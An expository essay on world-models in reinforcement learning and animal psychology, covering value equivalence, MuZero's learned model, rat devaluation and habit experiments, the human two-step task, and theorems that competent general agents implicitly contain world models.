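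Amir and colleagues give an example of a moving goal. An agent starts at 0 on a line, takes 30 random steps, and wants to finish between 1 and 3 and not between −3 and −1. It controls the average and the spread of its steps, but can change its policy only by a limited amount at a time. When the centre of the desired region moves from 2 to 2.5, the agent can't reach the new goal with a single policy change. Their algorithm adds an intermediate state that the agent can reach first, and from which it can reach the new goal.

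This solves the problem of getting from an old policy to a new one. But the agent has nothing to relearn about its world, because it knows exactly where each policy leads, since the sum of its steps follows a simple formula. The change would be harder for an agent that had thrown away details to suit its first goal.

Engineers usually deal with this by storing the goal separately from the rest of the model. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) notes that an agent with a new goal may not have to relearn how its environment works, but may have to adapt its reward predictor, value function or policy. This separation only works if what the agent learned about its environment didn't depend on the old goal.

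### Models that predict only what matters for reward

Many engineers have deliberately let the goal shape the model. A robot that has to predict every pixel of its next camera image uses much of its capacity on details irrelevant to its task. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls a representation "control sufficient" if an agent using it can do as well as one using its full history. The wider the range of tasks, the less such a representation can leave out. A walker can forget where the cafés are if they only ever want to reach the park, but not if they might want to go anywhere in town.

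Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) defined this idea precisely in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using the Bellman update, one round of the calculation that gave the grid's squares their values. For a given policy, the update takes any function that assigns a number to each state and replaces each number with the expected sum of the immediate reward and the next state's discounted number. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if they produce the same update for every pairing of a policy with a function.

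A value-equivalent model can be wrong about where actions lead. In the six-square grid with its goal at the top right, the top left and bottom middle squares both have a value of 0.86. Suppose the learner's model confuses them, so that from the start at the bottom left it predicts that moving up leads to the bottom middle and moving right leads to the top left. The model still gives each move the correct value, so the mistake does no harm. But if the goal moves to the bottom right, the top left square has a value of 0.75 and the bottom middle 0.98. The learner will move up, expecting to be one step from the goal, but will be three steps away.

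Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as the model has to serve more policies and functions, until only the true one is left. In the grid, four suitably different policies and six linearly independent functions would be enough to leave only the true model. Grimm and colleagues also show why an agent with limited capacity might prefer value equivalence. Among the models such an agent can represent, the one that best predicts the next state may give the wrong values, even when another gives exactly the right ones.

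The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019. It reached superhuman performance in Go, chess and shogi using a model it had learned. One neural network turns the current position into a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third predicts the value of a hidden state and which actions look promising there. During training, MuZero follows a sequence of actions it actually took and compares its predicted rewards, values and action choices with what happened and with the results of its own search. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) showed that a simplified version of MuZero's training error sets an upper limit on how far its model is from a form of value equivalence.

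### How MuZero's model handled unfamiliar policies

If MuZero's model were value equivalent for every policy, MuZero could use it to evaluate any plan. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) pointed to evidence that MuZero does not generalise perfectly on its own. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested MuZero's model directly. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 agents on the Atari game Breakout.

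The models predicted rewards a step or two ahead almost perfectly, but the errors grew over longer sequences, even for the policy that had produced the training data. He and his colleagues also checked every sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four in the other two. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the worse its model predicted the reward. In the two control tasks, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies the same agents later learned. An agent with such a model can fail to find a good plan because the model predicts too low a reward for it.

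MuZero normally searches mostly among actions that its policy already favours. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, search with the learned model still worked to some extent in the pole task but failed completely in the other control task and in Breakout. With the guidance restored, planning improved on the policy somewhat in both control tasks but not in Breakout. They concluded that the guidance keeps the search where the model is accurate. They tested only the original MuZero, in three small environments, and some later versions add training signals.

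Later work suggests that training on several goals makes a model much easier to reuse. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn only value functions and have no explicit world-model. A single goal can leave the model ambiguous, as in the grid. A second goal at the bottom right would expose the confusion, because the two squares would then have different values. They prove that in finite environments with chance, having as many goals as states is enough to determine the model for almost any choice of rewards. Without chance, one goal is usually enough, though the grid's single reward is an exception.

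Far fewer goals can work in practice. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move a simulated arm with two joints to four positions, then recovered a model of the arm's movements from the agent's value functions. The model was very accurate, although the value functions were quite inaccurate. Policies trained entirely inside the model did nearly as well as possible on new goals, including moving the joints at a particular speed, which the original agent had never had to do. Letcher and colleagues have not tested the method in very large finite environments or in ones the agent only partly sees.

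A model can also serve many goals without predicting states accurately. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) trained a model only to predict how soon an agent would reach each of many different goals. The part that predicts the effects of actions doesn't depend on the goal, while the part that estimates value does, so the agent can take on a new goal without retraining. On 17 sets of simulated movement and manipulation tasks, the agent succeeded 63.2 per cent of the time, against 32.9 per cent for the best comparable method without a model.

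When Hu and Xu trained the same system to predict its next hidden state instead, those predictions became far more accurate, but the success rate did not improve on any of the four datasets they examined. On one it fell from 79.2 per cent to zero. This is weaker evidence against predicting states than it looks, because the system had learned a representation that contained almost no information and was therefore easy to predict. Other methods include steps to prevent this known failure.

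The agent still had to stay close to familiar behaviour. Averaged over all 30 datasets, it succeeded 28 per cent of the time when it acted without planning. A standard search over possible actions lowered the success rate to 10 per cent, because it found unfamiliar actions that the model wrongly rated highly. Limiting the search to actions like those in the training data raised the rate to 52.1 per cent.

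## Rats with spoiled food and the evidence for goal-directed choice

An agent that plans with a model and one that relies on stored values can behave alike as long as nothing changes. Psychologists can't test an animal's model directly, as engineers can with MuZero's, so they change one thing, such as how much the animal values a food, and see whether its choices change accordingly.

The idea that animals have world-models goes back to the American psychologist Edward Tolman. In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik let hungry rats explore a maze without food for ten days. On the eleventh day they put food in the last box, and by the next day these rats made about as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there from the start. The rats had learned the layout without any reward, an effect psychologists call latent learning. Tolman later called what such rats acquire a cognitive map.

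Many psychologists preferred a simpler account based on Edward Thorndike's law of effect. On this account, reward strengthens the link between a stimulus and a response, and the animal doesn't need to anticipate what the response will bring. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, says the debate made little progress for most of the century because nobody had a good way to test the two accounts against each other.

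### The devaluation test

Suppose a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter takes the lever away, lets the rat eat some pellets and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel ill. After a few rounds, the rat avoids the pellets. The experimenter then gives the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces food.

A rat that uses a model can work out what pressing is worth from the outcomes it expects:

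$$Q(\text{press})=\sum_o P(o\mid\text{press})\,u(o),$$

where *u*(*o*) is the present worth of the outcome *o*. If one press in ten brings a pellet and a pellet is worth 10, pressing is worth 1. When illness lowers the pellet's worth to −5, the value of pressing drops to −0.5 at once, and the rat should stop.

A rat without a model has only a stored value, which it adjusts after each press by the rule

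$$Q \leftarrow Q+\alpha\,(r-Q),$$

where *r* is the reward it has just received and α sets how fast it learns. This rat has never pressed the lever and received a bad pellet, so its stored value is still 1. During the test its pressing will fade because no food arrives, but it will fade just as fast in a rat whose food is still good. With α = 0.1, the stored value falls to 0.35 after ten unrewarded presses in either case. If the experimenter delivered the spoiled pellets during the test, they would lower the stored value too, and the two kinds of rat would be hard to tell apart.

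In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) ran this test on hungry rats, which pressed a lever for one food and received a different food for free. By Nelson's account, the rats earned 50 rewards for single presses and another 50 at an average of one for every nine presses. Adams and Dickinson then made half the rats averse to the food they had worked for and, as a control, made the other half averse to the free food.

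In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than rats with an aversion to the free food. General sickness can't explain the difference, since both groups had been ill. A dislike of the box can't explain it either, at least in the second experiment, where the two foods alternated within each session. Adams and Dickinson later let the rats earn food again and confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats' pressing therefore depended on which food they expected and on what that food was now worth to them.

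### What long training changes

Christopher Adams, working alone, had earlier found that spoiling the food had no effect. In 1982 he reported experiments testing whether the result depended on the amount of training. The table summarises the results as Nelson describes them.

| Training | Did spoiling the food reduce pressing? |
|---|---|
| 100 rewards, one for each press | yes |
| 500 rewards, one for each press | no |
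| 100 rewards for about 500 presses, over two days | yes |
| 100 rewards for about 500 presses, over ten days | no |
| 100 earned rewards, plus several hundred free ones with the lever withdrawn | no |

The rats that had earned 500 rewards kept pressing for pellets they had learned to avoid. They still had the aversion, since they pressed less once pellets started to arrive again. Psychologists call such an act a habit, meaning that a stimulus triggers it without any representation of its outcome. It would be wrong to infer from the pressing that these rats wanted pellets, so habits are a serious problem for inferring aims from behaviour.

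The table also shows that repetition alone doesn't produce habits. Rats that pressed about 500 times in two days still adjusted to the spoiled food, while rats that earned only 100 rewards but ate many more for free did not. Anthony Dickinson and colleagues found in 1983 that the schedule matters too. Rats still adjusted if food had depended on the number of presses, but not if it had depended mainly on how much time had passed. On a timed schedule, pressing faster hardly brings more food.

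Dickinson proposes that an act stays goal-directed as long as the animal keeps experiencing how its behaviour affects the food. This could also explain why Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found no loss of sensitivity after long training. Their rats had several actions and more than one reward, so they kept experiencing what happened when they did something else. Nelson's experiments fit this explanation fairly well. Habits appeared as the rats settled into a steady rate of pressing, and long-trained rats became sensitive again when he changed the schedule or the size of the reward.

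Another test changes the link between the act and the food instead of the food's value. In a 1998 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues, rats pressed two levers for pellets. The experimenters then added free sugar solution, which arrived about every 30 seconds, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever learned to avoid that lever, while rats that had earned 360 on each kept pressing it.

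If a rat presses the lever less after its food is spoiled, it must somehow have represented the food. Continued pressing is weaker evidence that it did not, because a rat may keep pressing for several reasons. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, suggest that long training may make the represented outcome less specific rather than remove it. The rat might come to expect "tasty food" instead of a particular pellet. Its model would then be too coarse for an aversion to that pellet to affect its choice.

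Tolman proposed something similar after an experiment in which rats trained while thirsty kept seeking water when they were hungry. He thought long training had narrowed their cognitive maps. Dayan and Berridge suggest that researchers could test whether an animal expects only a general kind of outcome by changing the value of a whole class of rewards, for example by switching the animal between hunger and thirst. A rat that expects some kind of food should respond to this even if it ignores the spoiling of one pellet, whereas a pure habit should not change. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* complicates the interpretation further because its rats were insensitive to devaluation at the start of training, before a habit had time to form.

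### How an outcome gets its worth

The devaluation test assumes that the rat knows what the food is worth at the moment of choice. The rat may first have to learn this by eating the food in the relevant state, such as hunger. In 1992 Bernard Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a food they had never eaten before, then made some of them hungry and tested them all with no food delivered. *Animal emotion* reports that the hungry rats pressed no more than the others, but that rats that had already eaten the food while hungry did press more when hungry.

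The same thing happens with thirst. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes hungry rats that learned to earn pellets with one action and sugar solution with another. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead, the rats favoured the action that earned the solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning, in which an animal learns what an outcome is worth in its present bodily state by consuming it in that state. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* also reports incentive learning in mice.

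In Savage's terms, "a pellet" is not specific enough to be a consequence, because its worth depends on whether the rat is hungry. The consequences have to be "a pellet while hungry" and "a pellet while full". Balleine's rats knew that the lever brought pellets and could presumably tell that they were hungry, but they had no utility for "a pellet while hungry".

Illness seems to work in a similar way. Balleine and Dickinson gave thirsty rats one session of pressing for sugar solution, followed by one injection of lithium chloride. In the next test, only the rats that had tasted the sugar again beforehand pressed less. If the sugar had simply become a signal for illness, the other rats should have pressed less too. On Balleine and Dickinson's account, the illness leaves a hidden association that has no effect on choice until the rat tastes the sugar and finds it disgusting.

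Rescorla's results seemed to contradict this. His hungry rats earned pellets with one action and sugar solution with another. He then paired one of these foods with illness, just once. The rats cut back on the action that had earned that food, without tasting it again.

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, traced the disagreement to how close an action is to the food. In the earlier experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the reward. After the illness, those rats pushed the panel less even without tasting the food again. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain came directly before the reward.

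To test this explanation, they trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or, for half the rats, to do the reverse. After one session with sugar solution as the reward, half the rats were injected immediately with lithium chloride, which made them ill. The rest were injected six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the action nearer the reward less often than the others, but performed the earlier action just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats were injected immediately, and half then drank the sugar solution again. Drinking it again reduced the earlier action but had no further effect on the later one.

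A single sequence of actions thus seems to involve two ways of valuing the same drink. Balleine and colleagues attribute the effect on the later action to a Pavlovian process, in which a cue or place associated with a reward attracts or repels the animal, regardless of what approaching or retreating achieves. The earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned by tasting the drink. A rat can therefore start the sequence that leads to a drink but not complete it.

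### Salt that rats had only known as disgusting

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found a case where rats needed no new taste. They trained rats with a metal lever that appeared from one wall with a distinctive sound and signalled a squirt into the mouth of water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall signalled a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever signalled nothing. Pressing the levers neither produced nor prevented the squirts. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

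Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that mimic the brain's signals of salt shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they showed the rats the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Once their salt levels had returned to normal, the lever lost most of its attraction, although the rats hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

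A stored value can't account for this, because every experience the rats had of that lever was bad. Suppose the salt lever has a stored value of −1 and the sugar lever +1. If the new bodily state simply reversed stored values, the rats would have started to avoid the sugar lever. To change only one of them, the brain has to keep track of which liquid each lever predicts. Dayan and Berridge therefore argue for a model-based calculation, which for a bodily state *m* has the form

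$$V(\text{lever},m)=\sum_o P(o\mid\text{lever})\,r(o,m).$$

The rats had learned that the salt lever predicts salt, but it is unclear how they got *r*(salt, *m*) for a state *m* they had never been in. Evolution may have supplied it. *On the origin of the reward function* notes that psychologists and biologists commonly assume that some outcomes are innately good or bad, and that this can depend on the animal's state. Wild animals often run short of salt, so an inborn rule that salt is good when the body lacks it would be useful.

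The model may be very small. Dayan and Berridge cite an experiment in which rats without a neocortex still changed their response to salt cues when they needed salt. They suggest that the lever might simply call up some of the sensory qualities of salt, and the body's current need then gives those qualities a value. Such a model would need only one link between a cue and an outcome, which is much simpler than Tolman's map of a maze. They also admit that nobody has yet given a full algorithm for the calculation.

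### Whether the two results conflict

Balleine's hungry rats had to eat the food before their choices changed, while the salt-deprived rats changed their behaviour at once. The two experiments measured different actions. Balleine's rats pressed a lever to get food, whereas approaching the salt lever got the salt-deprived rats nothing. The results would be hard to reconcile if the brain used a single table of values for both. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, had already proposed that hunger and thirst influence action through two processes, one of them Pavlovian. The experiment with the chain and the lever supports this view.

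The division is not absolute. Dayan and Berridge list older experiments in which rats newly short of salt would also work for things they associated with it. They also describe a rival explanation by Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan, in which the animal has only one model. This model can estimate the food's new worth before the animal tastes it, but the estimate is uncertain because the bodily state is new. A habit's stored value doesn't reflect that uncertainty, so the habit, rather than the model, controls behavior until the animal tastes the food. Approaching a cue requires no estimate of what an action will achieve, so the model may be certain enough to control the approach. Dayan and Berridge consider the question open.

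The type of outcome could also matter. A rat can recognise salt by its taste, and the inborn rule would refer to that taste. The rat may have no such rule for an unfamiliar laboratory food, and may have to eat the food while hungry to learn that it relieves hunger. On this reading, an animal can value something it has never enjoyed only if it already represents the thing in terms that its inborn preferences cover.

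### The two-step task

Experimenters can't easily make people averse to a food, so many have used a task that separates planning from stored values without doing so. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced it. On each trial, a person chooses between two options, A and B. A usually leads to a green screen and B to a blue one, but each leads to the other screen 30 per cent of the time. The person then makes a second choice, which may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so the person has to keep learning.

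Planning and stored values predict different choices after a rare transition. Suppose someone values both screens at 0.5, chooses A, reaches the blue screen through a rare transition and wins. Blue's value rises to 0.6. A person who plans with the correct model now values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, and should switch to B. Someone who relies only on stored values should choose A again, having learned that choosing A led to a win.

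| Last trial | Stored values favour | The correct model favours |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | repeating | repeating |
| Common transition, no win | switching | switching |
| Rare transition, win | repeating | switching |
| Rare transition, no win | switching | repeating |

Daw and colleagues found signs of both model-based and model-free strategies in people's choices. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, which many researchers had linked to model-free learning, also reflected both strategies, in proportions that matched those in each person's behaviour. This is evidence against two wholly separate systems.

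The mixed pattern may arise simply because some participants misunderstood the task. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare showed that an agent that only plans can appear to use both strategies if its model of the task is wrong, and they found evidence that many participants had misunderstood the task. They also reported that people who received more detailed instructions made mostly model-based choices, with little or no sign of stored values.

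Suppose the person who chose A and landed on blue suspects that the odds have changed, and now thinks A leads to blue 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. A is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56 and B is worth 0.54. The person chooses A again, as someone with only stored values would, although the choice comes entirely from a model. The experimenter can therefore use the test to identify planning only if they know which model the person holds. This is the old difficulty of inferring an aim or a belief from behaviour, except that here the unknown is how the person chooses.

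Other features of the task add to the doubt:

- *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* showed by simulation that planning earns no more than using stored values in the original version, so a sensible person might not bother. Researchers have since made versions where it pays.
- *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* asks whether people instead learn whole sequences, such as "left, then right". Someone who wins after a rare transition and repeats the sequence will start with the same first choice.
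- *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* found no evidence of model-based planning in the task, either in patients with brain damage or in healthy people. Yet the same patients planned less deeply than the comparison groups in a board game, so the game detected a difference in planning that the two-step task missed.

### Looking for habits in people

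People do act from habit. Nelson quotes a man in a diary study who went to get his car out, passed his back porch on the way, and stopped to put on his boots and gardening jacket as if to work in the garden. Practice should therefore be able to turn a new goal-directed act into a habit, as it did in Adams's rats.

Showing that long training produces habits in people has proved surprisingly difficult. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five experiments in which it failed to do so. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reported that the other main test, in which responding prevents the reward, didn't reveal habits either. A few laboratory sessions may be too little practice compared with years of repeating an everyday routine. People also know that they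 are in an experiment and may watch for changes more closely than a rat does.

People who keep responding for a devalued outcome may not be acting out of habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that if the devaluation is too weak, researchers will mistake goal-directed acts for habits. Suppose a player values each point in a game at 1, and each press reliably earns a point but takes effort the player values at −0.1. The experimenter announces that the points no longer count, but the player thinks there is an even chance that they still do. Each press is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the player, who keeps pressing for that reason. Before calling this a habit, the experimenter has to measure what the points are still worth to that player.

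## A policy questioned until it reveals its world-model

Psychologists have to guess how a rat or a person chooses. For artificial agents, we can ask more generally whether any agent could be good at many different goals without a world-model.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that much intelligent behaviour needs no model. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) described mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices without a central store of facts about the office. Each robot ran several systems in parallel, and each system linked sensing directly to action. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can always look again has little need for a description.

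In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion for agents that can achieve a wide range of goals. They prove that anyone who can question such an agent can work out from its choices how its environment behaves.

An older theorem on the same question, from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", is weaker than the title suggests. As Richens and colleagues explain, the paper shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. A device that does the same thing in every state would qualify, and it need not contain any information about its surroundings.

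### Goals, competence and the error bound

The environment in the 2025 theorem is a Markov decision process without a reward. It has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence that the agent must complete in order, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth. Goals can also be joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

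Two numbers describe the agent's competence, a maximum depth *n* and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's policy π must satisfy

$$P(\text{success}\mid\pi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\text{success}\mid\pi').$$

If the best possible policy would achieve a goal 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.5, the agent must achieve it at least 30 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent was built or trained and don't require its preferences to satisfy any axioms.

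They prove that for *n* above 1, the policy determines an estimate of every transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

When *P* and δ are both 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 at a depth of 101 and 0.01 at a depth of 10,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a hundredth as often as the best policy on goals of depth 5,001 reveals the same probability to within 0.1.

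The bound is less useful for rare events. If *P* is 0.01 and δ is 0.5, the error at a depth of 101 can be 0.02, which is twice *P*. A competent agent may therefore ignore unlikely transitions.

### Ten tries at a sticking door

Suppose a robot can push a door that opens seven times in ten. We want to find this probability from the robot's policy, without watching it push the door. We give it a goal with two alternatives:

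- turn left first, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times;
- turn right first, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times.

After each push, the robot has to return to its place in front of the closed door, which it can always do eventually. It can't affect whether a push succeeds, so its only real decision is which way to turn first. We ask about each value of *k* in turn and note the robot's first move.

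| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | First move of an optimal robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

The robot switches at *k* = 7, which suggests a probability of about 7 in 10. An optimal robot would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more tries would narrow this range. By asking similar questions about every state, action and outcome, we can recover the whole transition function.

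A less competent robot may switch in the wrong place. With a δ of 0.5, it can choose an alternative that is at least half as likely as the other. It could therefore turn left at *k* = 6, since 0.35 is more than half of 0.65, or turn right at *k* = 7. But it can't make the wrong choice at 5 or 8, so it must switch at 6, 7 or 8. As the number of tries grows, the proportion of successes is increasingly likely to be close to 0.7, and the range of places where the robot can switch shrinks relative to the number of tries. Deep goals can therefore make up for a high failure rate.

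Each try adds two links to the chain, one for pushing the door and one for the result. The first turn adds one more, so ten tries need a depth of 21, and a depth of 101 allows 50 tries.

These questions resemble Savage's bets on the egg, but those bets reveal what the cook believes, whether or not she is right. The competence condition requires the robot to do well with the real door, so its choices reveal information about that door. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent only has to do well according to its own model, the same questions recover that model instead. Unlike Savage, they don't require the agent to rank every conceivable act.

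### A test, and an exception for short-sighted agents

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the questions in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with questions of depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, the average error was still 0.155 at depth 600, because asking deeper questions can't recover information the agent hasn't learned.

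Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method worked anyway because the agents did well on average. However, each agent had learned an explicit model and planned with it, and the researchers recovered the probabilities from its choices alone. The experiment therefore shows that questioning can uncover a model the agent already has, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

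A second theorem covers agents that pursue only goals to be achieved at the next step. Such an agent can be optimal without a model. If a robot has one push to get through either of two doors, it only needs to know which door is more likely to open. It would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that we can infer nothing about the size of any transition probability from such an agent's choices, because those choices would also be optimal in a world where every action had the same effect.

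### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If the agent can choose at random, δ has to be below 0.5. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide which way to turn. It succeeds half the time whatever *k* is, and even the best policy can at most succeed every time, so the robot's failure rate is never above 0.5. But its behaviour doesn't change with *k*, so we can't learn anything about the door from it. When δ is below 0.5, the robot has to favour the better alternative whenever the difference is large enough, and we can look for the value of *k* where its favourite changes. The estimate is less precise than for an agent that doesn't randomise. For the sticking door,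 with 50 tries and a δ of 0.2, the error bound rises from 0.07 to 0.12.

The result for hidden states is more surprising, since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the robot can complete the ten tries without knowing where it is. If it wanders and acts at random, it will eventually push the door ten times, perhaps without noticing. Only the choice of first turn needs any knowledge, and that choice still depends on how often the door opens.

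Cifuentes points out that this result relies on defining goals in terms of the real states. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know anything about the transitions. The robot that only wanted to see a lit lamp had a goal of this kind. The result might also fail if the agent had to hurry, because wandering at random is slow. A robot that can't tell states apart also can't learn the door's probability from experience, so someone would have to build that knowledge in.

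Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions are enough. The goal with ten tries covers all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure. We could instead ask the robot to choose between having the door open on each of the next *r* pushes and having it stay shut on the next push. The probability of three successes in a row is 0.34 and of four is 0.24, compared with 0.3 for one failure. An optimal robot therefore prefers three successes to one failure, but one failure to four successes. Only a probability between 0.68 and 0.72 fits both choices. This range is narrower than the earlier one, even though the goals have a depth of 9 instead of 21. Richens and colleagues used questions of this type in their experiment. Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than the original bound.

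### Agents that cope with a changed environment

An earlier theorem keeps the aim fixed and changes the environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision, which doesn't affect the environment. The observer knows the agent's utility function. Someone intervenes on the environment by changing how one or more variables behave, and tells the agent about the change. Without practice, the agent must choose a policy whose expected utility is within δ of the best possible.

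For example, a doctor has to decide whether to keep patients in hospital. Keeping a patient is always worth 0.6. Sending a patient home is worth 1 if the patient stays well and 0 if the patient becomes seriously ill. She should therefore keep patients when their chance of serious illness is above 0.4. Suppose only patients with a certain infection become seriously ill. We tell her that the share of infected patients on the ward has changed, and ask for her decision at each new share. If she starts keeping patients when half of them are infected, she is acting as if the infection leads to serious illness with probability *c*, where 0.5*c* = 0.4, so *c* = 0.8.

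Other changes reveal what she thinks causes what. Suppose the infection also causes fever, so that fever and serious illness usually occur together. We tell her that a harmless drug has given everyone on the ward a fever. She won't change her decision if she knows that the fever is only a symptom, but she may keep everyone in hospital if she knows only that fever and illness go together.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, an agent's responses to a large enough set of changes determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model's error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and an optimal agent's responses determine the model exactly. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable changes an outcome's spread but not its average. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a good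 causal model can find a good policy after any such change.

The condition is demanding because the agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment and with random mixtures of those changes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to still reveal part of the causal model.

The two theorems differ in what an agent must know. Suppose fever and illness appear within the same time step. An agent that plans for new goals only needs the probability of each combination of the two, and those probabilities can be the same whichever one causes the other. To predict what happens when a drug causes the fever, the agent also has to know whether fever causes illness or illness causes fever. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

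### Whether the agent has the model and uses it

In both theorems, the policy contains enough information for an observer to reconstruct a model, but the agent may not store that information in a form it can use. A robot could hold a table that lists "left" or "right" for each question about the door. The number 0.7 would not be in the table, and someone could find it only by looking up the answers for each *k* and seeing where they change. Levine makes the same point about the 2024 theorem, which leaves open whether and how the agent represents the model.

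The idea that an agent uses a lookup table becomes less plausible as the range of goals grows. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no real agent could store a separate answer for each. An agent that handled most of them would presumably have to compute its answers from something more compact. But this is only a plausibility argument, and the theorems use a small set of questions whose answers would fit in a table.

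The theorems also don't establish whether the agent plans with the model. Researchers can get evidence about this by looking inside the agent. Richens and Everitt describe a language model that learned to predict legal moves in Othello. Its internal activity contained a representation of the board, and when researchers altered it, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This is better evidence that a system uses what it represents, although a representation of the current board is only part of a world-model.

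Neither theorem shows that the agent has aims of its own. In the door example, the questioner supplies every goal, and the robot pursues whichever one it receives. An agent could have an excellent model of its environment and still have no preferences when it has no instructions.

These limits are compatible with part of Brooks's view. *Brooks*, a set of notes on his 1991 paper, attributes to him the idea that representations exist only in the eye of the observer. That fits the robot with the table, since the observer assembles the model. The notes also list language, problem solving, reasoning and memory as possible exceptions to his rejection of representations. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review which shares the paper's title, quotes him as saying that critics often took him to advocate no representation at all.

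The disagreement is about how much an agent can find out by looking. A robot crossing an office can check for obstacles as it goes. The robot at the door has to turn left or right before its first push, and it can't tell how often the door will open by looking at it. Richens and colleagues therefore argue that no agent can become competent at long and varied goals without learning how its environment works. Their argument doesn't count against robots with a few built-in tasks, such as those Brooks described. It is also consistent with an agent starting without a model and learning one by trial and error, as long as the agent isn't expected to be competent at once.

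### When the aim is unknown as well

We can recover the door's probability only because we know what the robot is trying to do. Richens and colleagues compare their method with two others, each of which also takes two things as known and works out the third:

| Known | Worked out | Method |
|---|---|---|
| World-model and goal | Policy | Planning |
| Policy and world-model | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
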